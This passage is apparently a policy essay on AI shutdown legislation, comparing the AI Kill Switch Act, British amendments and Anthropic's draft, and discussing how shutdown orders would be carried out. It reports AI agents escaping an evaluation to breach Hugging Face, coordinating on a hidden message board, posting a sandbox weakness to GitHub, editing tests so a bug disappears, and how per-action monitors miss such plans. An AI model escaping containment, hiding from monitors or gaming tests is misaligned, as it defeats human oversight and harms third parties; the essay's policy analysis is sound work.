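2. The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
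3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The bill gives examples of the fourth event, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gets access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second event requires any harm. The others are warning signs, so the Secretary could sometimes act before anyone dies. But the fourth is extremely broad. Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent instead edits the test so that the bug no longer shows up. On a literal reading, this would be a covered incident because the agent pursued an unintended goal.

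If a product handles 10 million tasks a day and does something like this once in a million tasks, the company would have to send CISA ten incident reports a day. Each incident would also give the Secretary grounds for an order. Officials would soon stop reading the reports closely, and a company could never be sure it was safe from an order. Limiting the fourth event to cases that cause or credibly threaten serious harm would remove most of these reports.

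The definition is weaker on deliberate misuse. If a terrorist persuaded a model to help make a poison that killed 50 people, the developer would not have intended the model's help. But a lawyer could argue that the terrorist, not the model, caused the deaths. The bill should cover weaponization explicitly.

The June dispute over Fable 5 also does not clearly fit any of the four events in the definition. Nobody reported deaths or large losses from the bypass, and the model had not escaped anyone's control. Lieu's office nevertheless presented the bill as an answer to the problems raised by both that dispute and the Hugging Face breach. As drafted, the bill would probably have left officials with the same export rules they used in June.

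### Reports, orders and penalties

Within 90 days of enactment, CISA would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or kinds of use, and shut the system down. The rule would also require a company to report a covered incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it.

The 15-day reporting deadline allows enough time to write a useful account of what went wrong, but it is far too long for an emergency, because the Secretary cannot respond to an incident that nobody has reported. OpenAI's September escape lasted about two and a half hours. Congress has already addressed this problem for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, in a 2022 law that set a 72-hour deadline for reports to CISA. An AI law could require a brief notice within a few hours and the full report within 15 days.

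Once the Secretary has determined that an incident has occurred, and has consulted the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Elsewhere the bill lists measures of increasing severity:

- slowing the system down, or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
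- suspending it
- shutting it down

The same list includes moving services that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version.

Lieu's office describes this graduated response as one of the bill's main features, but CISA only has to consider requiring companies to build it. The Secretary could order a company to disable a model's hacking abilities and then learn that it had built only an off switch. The company would either be unable to comply or have to shut down the whole model, which is much more drastic than the Secretary wanted. The bill could prevent this by obliging CISA to impose the requirement.

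The bill does not mention training. An order to "shut down" a system might cover a model still in training, but the other required abilities all concern running the model or giving people access to it. Drafters who want the power to stop a training run should include it explicitly, especially because no American law clearly grants it.

A company that receives an order must preserve the model's weights and activity logs, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. CISA then checks compliance by audit, inspection or other means. The Secretary must report the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and no expiry date for the order.

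The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider it. The Secretary then has five days to reply, and the request fails if no reply comes. The order stays in force meanwhile, so a company that used its full 48 hours could be bound by it for a week before learning the outcome. The company also has 60 days to challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington.

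Fines can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, in each case after notice and a chance for a hearing. Because these maximums are fixed sums, they are hardest on the smallest companies covered. A $20 million fine is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company at the $500 million annual minimum, but about 15 per cent of daily revenue for a company with $50 billion a year. The larger company might pay that for a while if it thought the order was wrong. Its maximum European fine, at 3 per cent of annual revenue, would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the $20 million American fine. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, and executives who defied a judge would risk punishment for contempt.

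### The Hugging Face breach

The breach that made the bill urgent involved two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that the company had not yet released. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* says that Hugging Face reported the breach about a week before 21 July, when OpenAI publicly attributed it to its own models. According to Senator Sanders's office, OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover the breach, so the agents must have got out by about 8 July.

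For a week, the public knew about an attack but not whose models had carried it out. If officials knew no more than that, the Secretary would not have known whom to send an order to. The Act would not have helped, because it requires reports only from the AI company, which may be the last to notice. Victims and cloud providers should also be able to report a suspected AI attack, and CISA would need staff who could trace it.

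The reporting deadline would not have sped things up either. If OpenAI learned of the breach only when Hugging Face reported it, on about 14 July, the Act would have given it until 29 July to tell the government, but OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July.

The Act might not have applied to the breach, because a covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), as Broadband Breakfast quotes it.

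On one reading, this puts the breach outside the Act. The models were taking a test when they broke out, and they attacked Hugging Face to do better on it. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that uses adversarial methods and simulates real conditions. It does not define "other structured testing", but those words must refer to tests that lack at least one of these features, and the missing feature could be the controlled environment. A badly contained test would then still qualify as structured testing, and everything the models did during it would be exempt.

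The opposite reading depends on where the harm occurred. Hugging Face's systems were not part of OpenAI's test, and the company had not agreed to take part. Once the models reached those systems, they were acting outside the test in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the evaluation was still running. The purpose of the exclusion supports this reading. Testers deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and a company that had to report it every time they succeeded would have a reason to test less. That concern does not apply once a model attacks somebody else's computers.

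The sponsors took the second view when they said that the bill "addresses the problems caused by" the breach. But the same sentence in their announcement also describes future incidents in which a "deployed" model goes rogue, and one of the models involved in the breach had not been deployed. Courts also give little weight to press releases. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a day before Hugging Face's report and eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The exclusion was therefore probably written before the drafters could have considered how it would apply to this case.

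The first reading fits the words better, and a company's lawyers would certainly argue for it. Even if they lost, the government would have to show that one of the four events had occurred. Nobody reported deaths or anything close to $100 million in damage, so the government would probably have to rely on the broad loss-of-control clause. OpenAI could reply that it had told the models to hack, and the government would answer that OpenAI had not told them to hack Hugging Face.

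Congress could avoid this argument by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion as soon as a system acts on any computer, account or network outside the test environment without its owner's permission. Companies could still provoke misbehavior in private tests, but an escape would no longer be excluded once it affected someone else.

### Three other designs

The Labour MP Alex Sobel and eleven supporters from several parties proposed New Clause 12 to a UK cybersecurity bill, set out in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had helped to compromise an important network and that this posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe harm to human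 life.

The clause covers preparation in more detail than the American bill does. Data centres would need to have equipment that lets them comply, maintain secure channels to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have to explain any direction to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate.

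But the clause only allows ministers to make regulations that would create the power. If they never made them, they would have no more authority in an emergency than before. The right to go to the High Court applies only when officials close premises or turn off systems because they suspect an operator of breaking the preparation rules. The court could cancel or change those measures and order compensation. This right does not cover the original shutdown direction, although an operator could still seek ordinary judicial review of it.

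MPs debated the bill on 16 June, four days after the US government's order against Fable 5. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, cited that order as a warning about relying on American suppliers. In August the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, printed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). It also covers companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale and adds prison terms of up to two years.

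The revision also contains a numbering mistake that affects a safeguard. The new paragraph on prison terms changed the numbering of those after it, but the cross-references stayed the same. As printed, the duty to tell operators about the High Court therefore refers to the paragraph on criminal sentences instead of the one on closing premises.

The British government rejected the idea on 11 September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, quotes the Cabinet Office as saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC, the government reasoned that blocking a model in Britain achieves little if people elsewhere can still use or build it. That objection is serious if the dangerous system is running in America, but weaker if it is running in a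 British data centre, and Sobel told MPs that Greater London is Europe's largest data-centre market.

On 19 October, ministers proposed their own amendment to gain some authority over AI companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. In a critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) says the amendment would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. Smith worries that companies will respond by launching later in Britain, and cites research that found they had already delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases there compared with the United States.

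Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent threat of harm to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. The company had been circulating the confidential text in Congress before Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web. Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring court approval first, because it had lost two products for 18 days to an order issued without a hearing, but that experience is also a fair argument for the requirement.

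The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would be the least useful in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a system of audits and transparency reports, and Broadband Breakfast also lists incident reporting. Neither account mentions a power to order a shutdown. Trahan told Nextgov/FCW that the attack on Hugging Face could be the first in a series of escalating accidents (*Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, 2026). Her bill, however, would mainly help officials understand such accidents.

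| Design | What has to happen | Who decides | How a company can object | Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | One of four incidents has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Asks the Secretary to reconsider, or goes to the appeals court, after the order | Disputed, because of the testing exclusion |
| British amendment | AI has helped compromise a network, with a catastrophic risk | A minister | High Court, for enforcement measures | No, unless it threatened a catastrophe |
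| Anthropic's draft | Imminent threat to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | A court | Before the court rules | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act | No emergency clause reported | Nobody | Does not arise | Reports and audits only |

The two American bills would complement each other, since audits and incident reports would give the Secretary better evidence for an order, but their sponsors disagree about state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding substantive duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that stops states from going beyond federal standards. On 19 November Trahan's office published a summary of a revised approach that would keep state laws that protect people better, so a compromise looks possible.

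### Narrow and broad triggers

A trigger that requires deaths or heavy losses is hard for officials to fabricate, but it can delay action. Ten people have to die before the Secretary can rely on the first half of the Act's harm test, and accountants may need weeks to establish that damage has reached $100 million. Anthropic's draft requires a much larger harm, but an imminent threat of it is enough, so a court could in principle act before anyone had been hurt.

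The Act has no equivalent for imminent harm. If intelligence officers learned that a model would attack a power grid tomorrow, the Secretary could do nothing under the Act unless the model had already concealed something, resisted a shutdown or pursued an unintended goal. Adding "or is about to occur" would fix this, but it would also let officials act on predictions that may be wrong.

The government should need more certainty to issue a more costly order. Suppose an AI system might cause $20 billion in damage and either of two orders would prevent it. Slowing the system for a few days would cost its users $20 million, so it is worth doing if the chance of disaster is above 0.1 per cent. A full shutdown would cost $1 billion, so the chance has to be above 5 per cent. A single trigger cannot suit both orders. If Congress sets it at 0.1 per cent, officials can shut systems down on weak evidence,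 and if Congress sets it at 5 per cent, they can't take cheap precautions while they investigate.

The Act leaves the choice of order to the Secretary, who must keep each order proportionate. A more precise law would set a different trigger for each level of order. Signs such as concealment or an unauthorised change to safety restrictions could justify an order to save the logs, slow the system or disable one capability for a few days. A shutdown would require serious harm that had already happened or was imminent. Officials would still make mistakes under the lower trigger, but those mistakes would do much less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

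Broad triggers also affect how companies behave before any order is issued. If a company risks a shutdown by admitting that its model concealed something, its staff may look less hard for concealment. A mild first step makes honest reporting less risky. The Act requires the Secretary to take voluntary disclosure into account when setting a fine, but not when deciding what to order.

### One official or several

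Under the Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides alone, with advice from the other two officials. The British amendment also gives the decision to one minister. Having a single decision-maker is fast and makes it clear who is responsible, but it also means that one person's bad judgment is enough to shut down a product with millions of users or leave a dangerous one running.

A simple calculation shows the effect of requiring more people to agree. Suppose three officials judge independently, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, both in real emergencies and in false alarms.

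| Rule | Needless orders in false alarms | Missed real emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 10% | 10% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates needless orders, but the officials would then miss more than a quarter of real emergencies. A majority vote leads to fewer needless orders and fewer missed emergencies than one official deciding alone. But real officials are not independent. The three named in the Act serve the same president, who can dismiss them, and they would probably read the same briefing in a crisis. If they all relied on one mistaken report, their vote would be no more reliable than one official's decision.

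Involving several decision-makers helps most when they have different expertise. CISA knows about attacks on networks, while the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows about testing models. Consulting Commerce should bring the Center's view to the Secretary, but under the Act a brief phone call would count as consultation. The Act could require the Center to give a short written opinion, which the Secretary could overrule with stated reasons.

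Waiting for signatures takes time, and an emergency can happen outside office hours. The law could limit the delay by letting the Secretary act alone for the first 72 hours and requiring a second official's written agreement after that. It should also name deputies who can act if the Secretary is unreachable.

### Order first or court first

The Act lets the government act first and answer to a court later, while Anthropic's draft requires it to go to court first. Acting first is easiest to justify when a system has already escaped. Government lawyers could hardly have gathered evidence, drafted an application and found a judge before OpenAI's September escape was over.

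However, courts can act faster than many people expect. An American federal judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, for up to 14 days. A law could name judges who are always on call, have security clearance and can consult a technical expert. Going to court first would then take perhaps half a day. That delay would hardly matter in a dispute like the one over Fable 5, where the government was concerned about a weakness that somebody might exploit, but it could matter a great deal if agents were breaking into one company after another.

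Acting first makes mistakes expensive. If a wrongful shutdown costs a company and its customers $50 million a day, a week's wait for the Secretary's answer costs $350 million, and the appeals court, which has no deadline under the Act, may take far longer. Judges could suspend the order in the meantime, but they are often reluctant to overrule the executive on national security at short notice, particularly when the government says lives are at risk.

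Congress could combine the two by letting an order take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless a judge confirmed it. In the example, a mistaken order would cost $150 million at most before a court examined it, and officials would know from the start that they had three days to produce evidence. The judge would need a standard, such as whether the incident probably met the trigger and whether a milder order would have been enough.

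If a model is still on sale and has harmed nobody, officials could go to court first with little risk. The company would be present to explain its safeguards, and the government could ask for an immediate order if the danger grew during the hearing.

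## Limiting the power against misuse

One objection to a shutdown power, however carefully Congress drafts the trigger, is that officials use emergency powers for purposes the legislature never intended and keep using them after the emergency is over. Control over AI systems that much of society depends on would be unusually valuable, so officials would be more tempted than usual to misuse it. On this argument, someone in government would sooner or later use a law meant for stopping runaway models to punish a company or extract something from it.

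### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's contract terms barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later noted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that a company can hardly be both a threat to national security and essential to it.

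After Anthropic refused, President Trump told every federal agency on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two procurement laws. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025, against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

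The government's case rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed the company's limits. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the Pentagon on similar grounds, arguing that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses.

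Anthropic replied that it had stated its limits openly and that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. It had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. It also gave the court evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government did not dispute this evidence and stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

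Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Michael had written his memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" on a new contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings with contractors.

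A month later the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress never meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its own restrictions. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

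The outcomes differed partly because the two laws define the risk differently. The 2010 law in Lin's case covers an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. The 2018 law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority read that to include a well-intentioned supplier, and said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anyone drafting a shutdown power should therefore expect officials to apply its wording as broadly as it allows. The loss-of-control clause in the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers any unintended goal, is at least as broad as the 2018 definition.

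This dispute and the export order of June 2026 are good evidence that officials will stretch security powers to deal with an AI company. It is less certain that they broke the law, because the appeals court has so far accepted one of the two designations.

### Emergencies that never end

In 1973 a Senate committee found that four presidential emergencies were still in force, one dating from the bank closures of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, under which an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Renewal soon became routine. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, during the hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency. Presidents were also still renewing the emergency declared on 14 September 2001 more than two decades after the September 11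 attacks.

Congress originally kept the right to end an emergency by its own vote. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that such votes have no legal force unless they go to the president for signature. Congress now needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. In 2019 it voted twice to end the emergency President Trump had declared at the southern border. Trump vetoed both resolutions, and both attempts to override him failed.

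Most long-running emergencies support sanctions on foreigners, who have little influence in Washington. A shutdown order would hurt an American company and its customers, who would press hard to end it. The June export order lasted 18 days. But the Pentagon's designation has no end date and was still in force in late November, almost nine months after Hegseth signed it. An order is likely to last longest when officials use it to get a concession that the company will not make.

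### What control over a model is worth

Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. The measures came as it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). An official who can impose losses on that scale may never need to issue an order, because a private threat may be enough, and it leaves no order for a judge to review. If a shutdown would cost a company $1 billion, and its executives see a one in ten chance that an official will carry out a threat to order one, they would do better to accept any demand that costs them less than $100 million.

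Shutting down one company also helps its rivals. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. The deal shows what a competitor could gain from a shutdown, but its timing doesn't prove favouritism, since the Pentagon needed a replacement.

Officials could also use the power against a company's customers. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a company to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law, or merely the company's terms of service. An emergency order may require such a suspension after a real incident, so a Secretary could try to cut off a newspaper or a campaign group. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but only the company has an express right to challenge it, and the company might rather lose one customer than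 fight the government.

A shutdown power is less useful to a would-be censor than control of the whole internet, because people can switch to another company's model. That protection would weaken if most people came to depend on one or two companies.

### The internet kill switch of 2010

Congress has faced this objection before. In 2009 Senators Jay Rockefeller and Olympia Snowe proposed a bill that would have let the government disconnect certain networks or websites in an emergency. The idea was so unpopular that an amended version of the bill dropped it, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal (2011).

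On 10 June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act, which would have let the president impose emergency measures on the operators of critical networks. CNET's *Senators propose granting president emergency Internet power* (2010) reported that the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, feared the measures would include shutting down traffic on private systems. According to EPIC's *Cybersecurity Legislation Moves Forward in Congress* (2010), a Senate committee added limits and approved the bill unanimously two weeks later. One limit required the president to get Congress's approval after 120 days.

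The bill never reached a vote of the full Senate. Lieberman had made it harder to defend by telling CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and that America needed the same ability (IVN's *Internet kill switch would pose a clear and present danger*). A later draft barred courts from reviewing which systems the government designated as critical. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off most of the country's internet during mass protests. Days later, the campaign group Free Press (2011) attacked the bill for its vague definition of an emergency and its lack of effective checks. The senators then proposed a version that expressly forbade the president to shut down the internet (Horbrook, 2011, *Senators Seek Ban on Internet 'Kill Switch'*), but Congress did not pass that either.

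When Congress rejected the bill, it left the president's older wartime power in place and gave up the bill's 120-day limit. *There's No (New) Internet Kill Switch* (Claburn, 2010) quotes Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who said that the bill contained no kill switch but that one already existed in law. The Senate committee had made the same point about section 706 of the Communications Act, the source of the wartime power.

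### Replies from supporters

Supporters of an AI shutdown power similarly argue that governments will act in a crisis with or without a suitable law, and that without one they will improvise with fewer limits. Ted Lieu said this about the June export order, and the Pentagon dispute partly supports him. The 2010 procurement law required Hegseth to explain in writing why milder measures would not work, and to discuss them in notices to Congress. His letters to six sets of legislators were identical and discussed no milder measures. Lin relied on these failures to strike down the designation. President Trump's post to federal agencies cited no statute, so a court had no such steps to check.

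However, a new power with good safeguards does not remove the old ones. Hegseth used the 2010 and 2018 laws together, and when Lin struck down one designation, the other survived. If the AI Kill Switch Act passed as drafted, an administration that could not meet its trigger could still send another export-control letter. Anthropic's draft bill addresses this by letting only the Commerce Department seek a suspension and barring other agencies from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The argument about improvisation is persuasive only for a law with such a clause.

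Supporters can also say that refusing the power leaves the decision to unelected company executives. The Washington judges took a related worry seriously, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and make military operations fail. But the Pentagon wanted fewer limits on AI, while the groups campaigning for a shutdown power want more. Those groups should consider that a future Secretary may be hostile to the most cautious companies, which may also be the ones that report the most incidents.

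Their other main reply is that a wrongful shutdown is easier to undo than a missed emergency. A company can restart a model the next day, but nobody can recall agents that have copied themselves onto other people's computers. This is usually true, although a hospital that loses a system it depends on may suffer harm that restarting the system can't undo.

### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Abuse it blocks | Delay it adds | Text that contains it |
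|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic expiry | Orders that outlast the danger | None | MIRI's draft agreement, for emergency changes to thresholds |
| Court review before the order | Orders without evidence | Hours to days | Anthropic's draft |
| Court review after the order | Unlawful orders, once they have done some harm | None | AI Kill Switch Act |
| Notice to the legislature | Secret orders | None | British amendment, within seven days; AI Kill Switch Act, with no deadline |
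| Published reasons | Pretexts | An hour or two | British amendment, through the minister's explanation to Parliament |
| Agreement of a second official | One person's grudge or error | Minutes to a day | None; the AI Kill Switch Act requires only consultation |
| Compensation | Careless orders | None | British amendment, for enforcement measures only |
| Closed list of orders | Demands unrelated to the danger | None | Anthropic's draft, which allows only a halt to release or use |

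An expiry date on an order limits misuse only if someone other than the official who issued the order decides whether to renew it. Congress can also put an expiry date on the power itself. It did so in 2001 for some of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, renewed them several times, and let three of them lapse in March 2020. Those three lasted more than 18 years, but ending them did not require a two-thirds majority to override a veto.

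Court review after an order can be very slow. Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin blocked the government's measures 17 days later, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. The Washington court took 30 days to refuse a temporary halt and 200 days to decide the case, although it had agreed to hurry, according to the timeline in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When it refused the halt, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with the military during a conflict. The AI Kill Switch Act would also send companies to the Washington court. A deadline for the judges would help, as would a right to go to an ordinary trial court first.

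A right to complain afterwards can even weaken a company's case. The Pentagon skipped advance notice to Anthropic, claiming urgency. The Washington judges called any error harmless because the company had since argued its case to Hegseth and lost. The Act's 48-hour petition to the Secretary might have the same effect, so Congress should state that the petition does not replace a hearing before a judge.

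In the Pentagon case, notifying the legislature did little at the time, since no committee asked for more information, but it later gave Lin a written record to test. Published reasons would have helped sooner. The Pentagon did not show Anthropic its full reasons until after the company sued, and by then the public label had been in place for days. If Michael's memo had been public on the first day, Anthropic could have answered at once that it had no way to switch off an installed model. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require published reasons, and it exempts nonpublic company submissions from freedom-of-information laws. Officials could publish a one-page summary of their reasons and keep technical details secret.

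The rules for the 2010 law required two officials to recommend a designation jointly, based on a risk assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence under secretary. Both officials signed, but the assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time. A second signature therefore protects a company only if the signer has independent evidence and no stake in the dispute. Anthropic's draft comes closer to this, because an outside evaluator reports an imminent danger, the Commerce Department applies for a suspension and a judge decides. But the company may be paying the evaluator, who also has up to 72 hours to report after finishing an assessment. That is too slow for an escape in progress.

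The Gladstone plan also proposed compensation, which discourages careless orders but would not stop an official with a grudge, because taxpayers would pay. If the government had to pay whenever a danger failed to appear, officials might also hesitate to issue justified orders. Paying only when the evidence available at the time of the order did not meet the trigger would avoid this.

A closed list of permitted actions is the simplest protection against the kind of pressure Anthropic faced. The AI Kill Switch Act says that an order "may include" certain actions, which leaves room for others. An official might argue that the company should retrain its model or change what it refuses to do as a proportionate response to an incident. If the law allowed only the listed steps of slowing, restricting, suspending and shutting down, a company could reject such a demand without waiting for a court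 to decide what "proportionate" means.

Five of these protections add no delay, so the need for speed doesn't justify leaving them out. None of the five stops officials from privately threatening companies with an order. To address this, Congress could require officials to record every warning they give a company about a possible order and send the record to a bipartisan committee.

### An emergency over a weekend

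Approval by a judge is the safeguard that most clearly adds delay, especially at a weekend. The government moved against Anthropic twice, in February and June, both times on a Friday afternoon, and OpenAI's September escape happened on a Sunday.

Suppose that at 2 am on a Saturday AI agents escape from a laboratory and break into one company, and the number of victims doubles every six hours. By 8 pm there are eight victims, and the Secretary decides to order a shutdown. The developer objects that it can contain the agents without one. The law requires a judge's approval within 24 hours, which could mean either that the order takes effect at once and lapses if no judge approves it in that time, or that it can't take effect until a judge approves it.

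| Rule | Order takes effect | Victims by then | Cost of a false alarm before the judge rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order first, judge within 24 hours | Saturday, 8 pm | 8 | Up to $50 million |
| Judge first, deciding in 6 hours | Sunday, 2 am | 16 | None |
| Judge first, taking all 24 hours | Sunday, 8 pm | 128 | None |
| Judge first, once the courts open | Monday, 8 am | 512 | None |

In the table, a shutdown is assumed to cost the developer and its customers $50 million a day. If each break-in does $5 million of damage, waiting 24 hours for the judge in a real emergency adds 120 victims and $600 million of damage, while acting first in a false alarm wastes $50 million. Acting first is therefore better if the chance of a real emergency exceeds about 8 per cent (50 ÷ 650), assuming that repairs take equally long whenever the shutdown begins.

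If a faster judge rules within six hours, waiting adds eight victims and $40 million of damage, while a needless shutdown costs $12.5 million. Acting before the ruling is then justified only if the chance of a real emergency exceeds about 24 per cent. The speed of the incident matters even more. If the number of victims doubled only every two days, a 24-hour wait would add about three victims and $17 million of damage, and officials would need to be about 75 per cent sure the emergency was real before acting.

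A single rule would therefore be wrong for many incidents. Congress could let the Secretary act before a judge rules only if the Secretary certifies that the harm would grow substantially in the meantime, and require the judge to review that claim along with the rest. Lin found that the Pentagon had shown no urgency, while the Washington judges accepted its need to move quickly, so Congress should specify what evidence of urgency is enough.

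The law should also say what happens to an emergency order if no judge responds. Cancelling the order gives better protection against abuse, because if orders stood by default, officials would have a reason to issue doubtful ones late on a Friday. But a missed phone call could then put a dangerous system back online, so this rule works only if officials can always reach an on-call judge.

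## Carrying out a shutdown order

A shutdown order takes effect only when people at the company carry it out. Before anyone can issue one, someone has to notice that a system is misbehaving and trace the problem to its source. Afterwards, engineers have to stop the model's output, cut off users' access, look for other copies, save the records and eventually restore the service. The table gives times from 2026 incidents and procedures where available, and rough estimates elsewhere.

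| Step | Who acts | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer's monitors, or a victim | Under 15 minutes in OpenAI's September escape, nearly two weeks in July |
| Trace | Security engineers, victims, cloud companies | Seconds for a labelled job inside a laboratory, a week or more from outside |
| Decide | Company staff, or the Secretary of Homeland Security | Up to 30 minutes in OpenAI's procedure, no set time for the Secretary |
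| Transmit | Officials and the company's duty staff | Minutes, if both sides have prepared |
| Stop output | Engineers or an automatic system | At most 35 seconds for OpenAI's research jobs |
| Cut off users | The company | About four and a half hours in June, from the letter's arrival |
| Find other copies | The company, its partners and customers | Days, and perhaps never completely |
| Preserve records | Engineers | Hours, starting before anyone clears the machines |
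| Restore service | The company, with officials' consent after an order | 18 days in June |

### Noticing that something is wrong

According to Fortune (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes for one another on a message board that OpenAI's employees did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told the magazine that closely checking agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI had been monitoring the work it considered riskiest, but not every job in which a model used tools.

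Under the procedure OpenAI announced in August, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they should pause the work. An agent could therefore run for an hour after detection even if the teams and the system meet both time limits.

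The investigators need the full sequence of actions because each one can look harmless on its own. OpenAI described a model that spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sealed environment, found one and posted its work on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Earlier models had given up. Some models now work unaided for days or weeks, and a monitor that checks one action at a time could approve every step without detecting their overall purpose.

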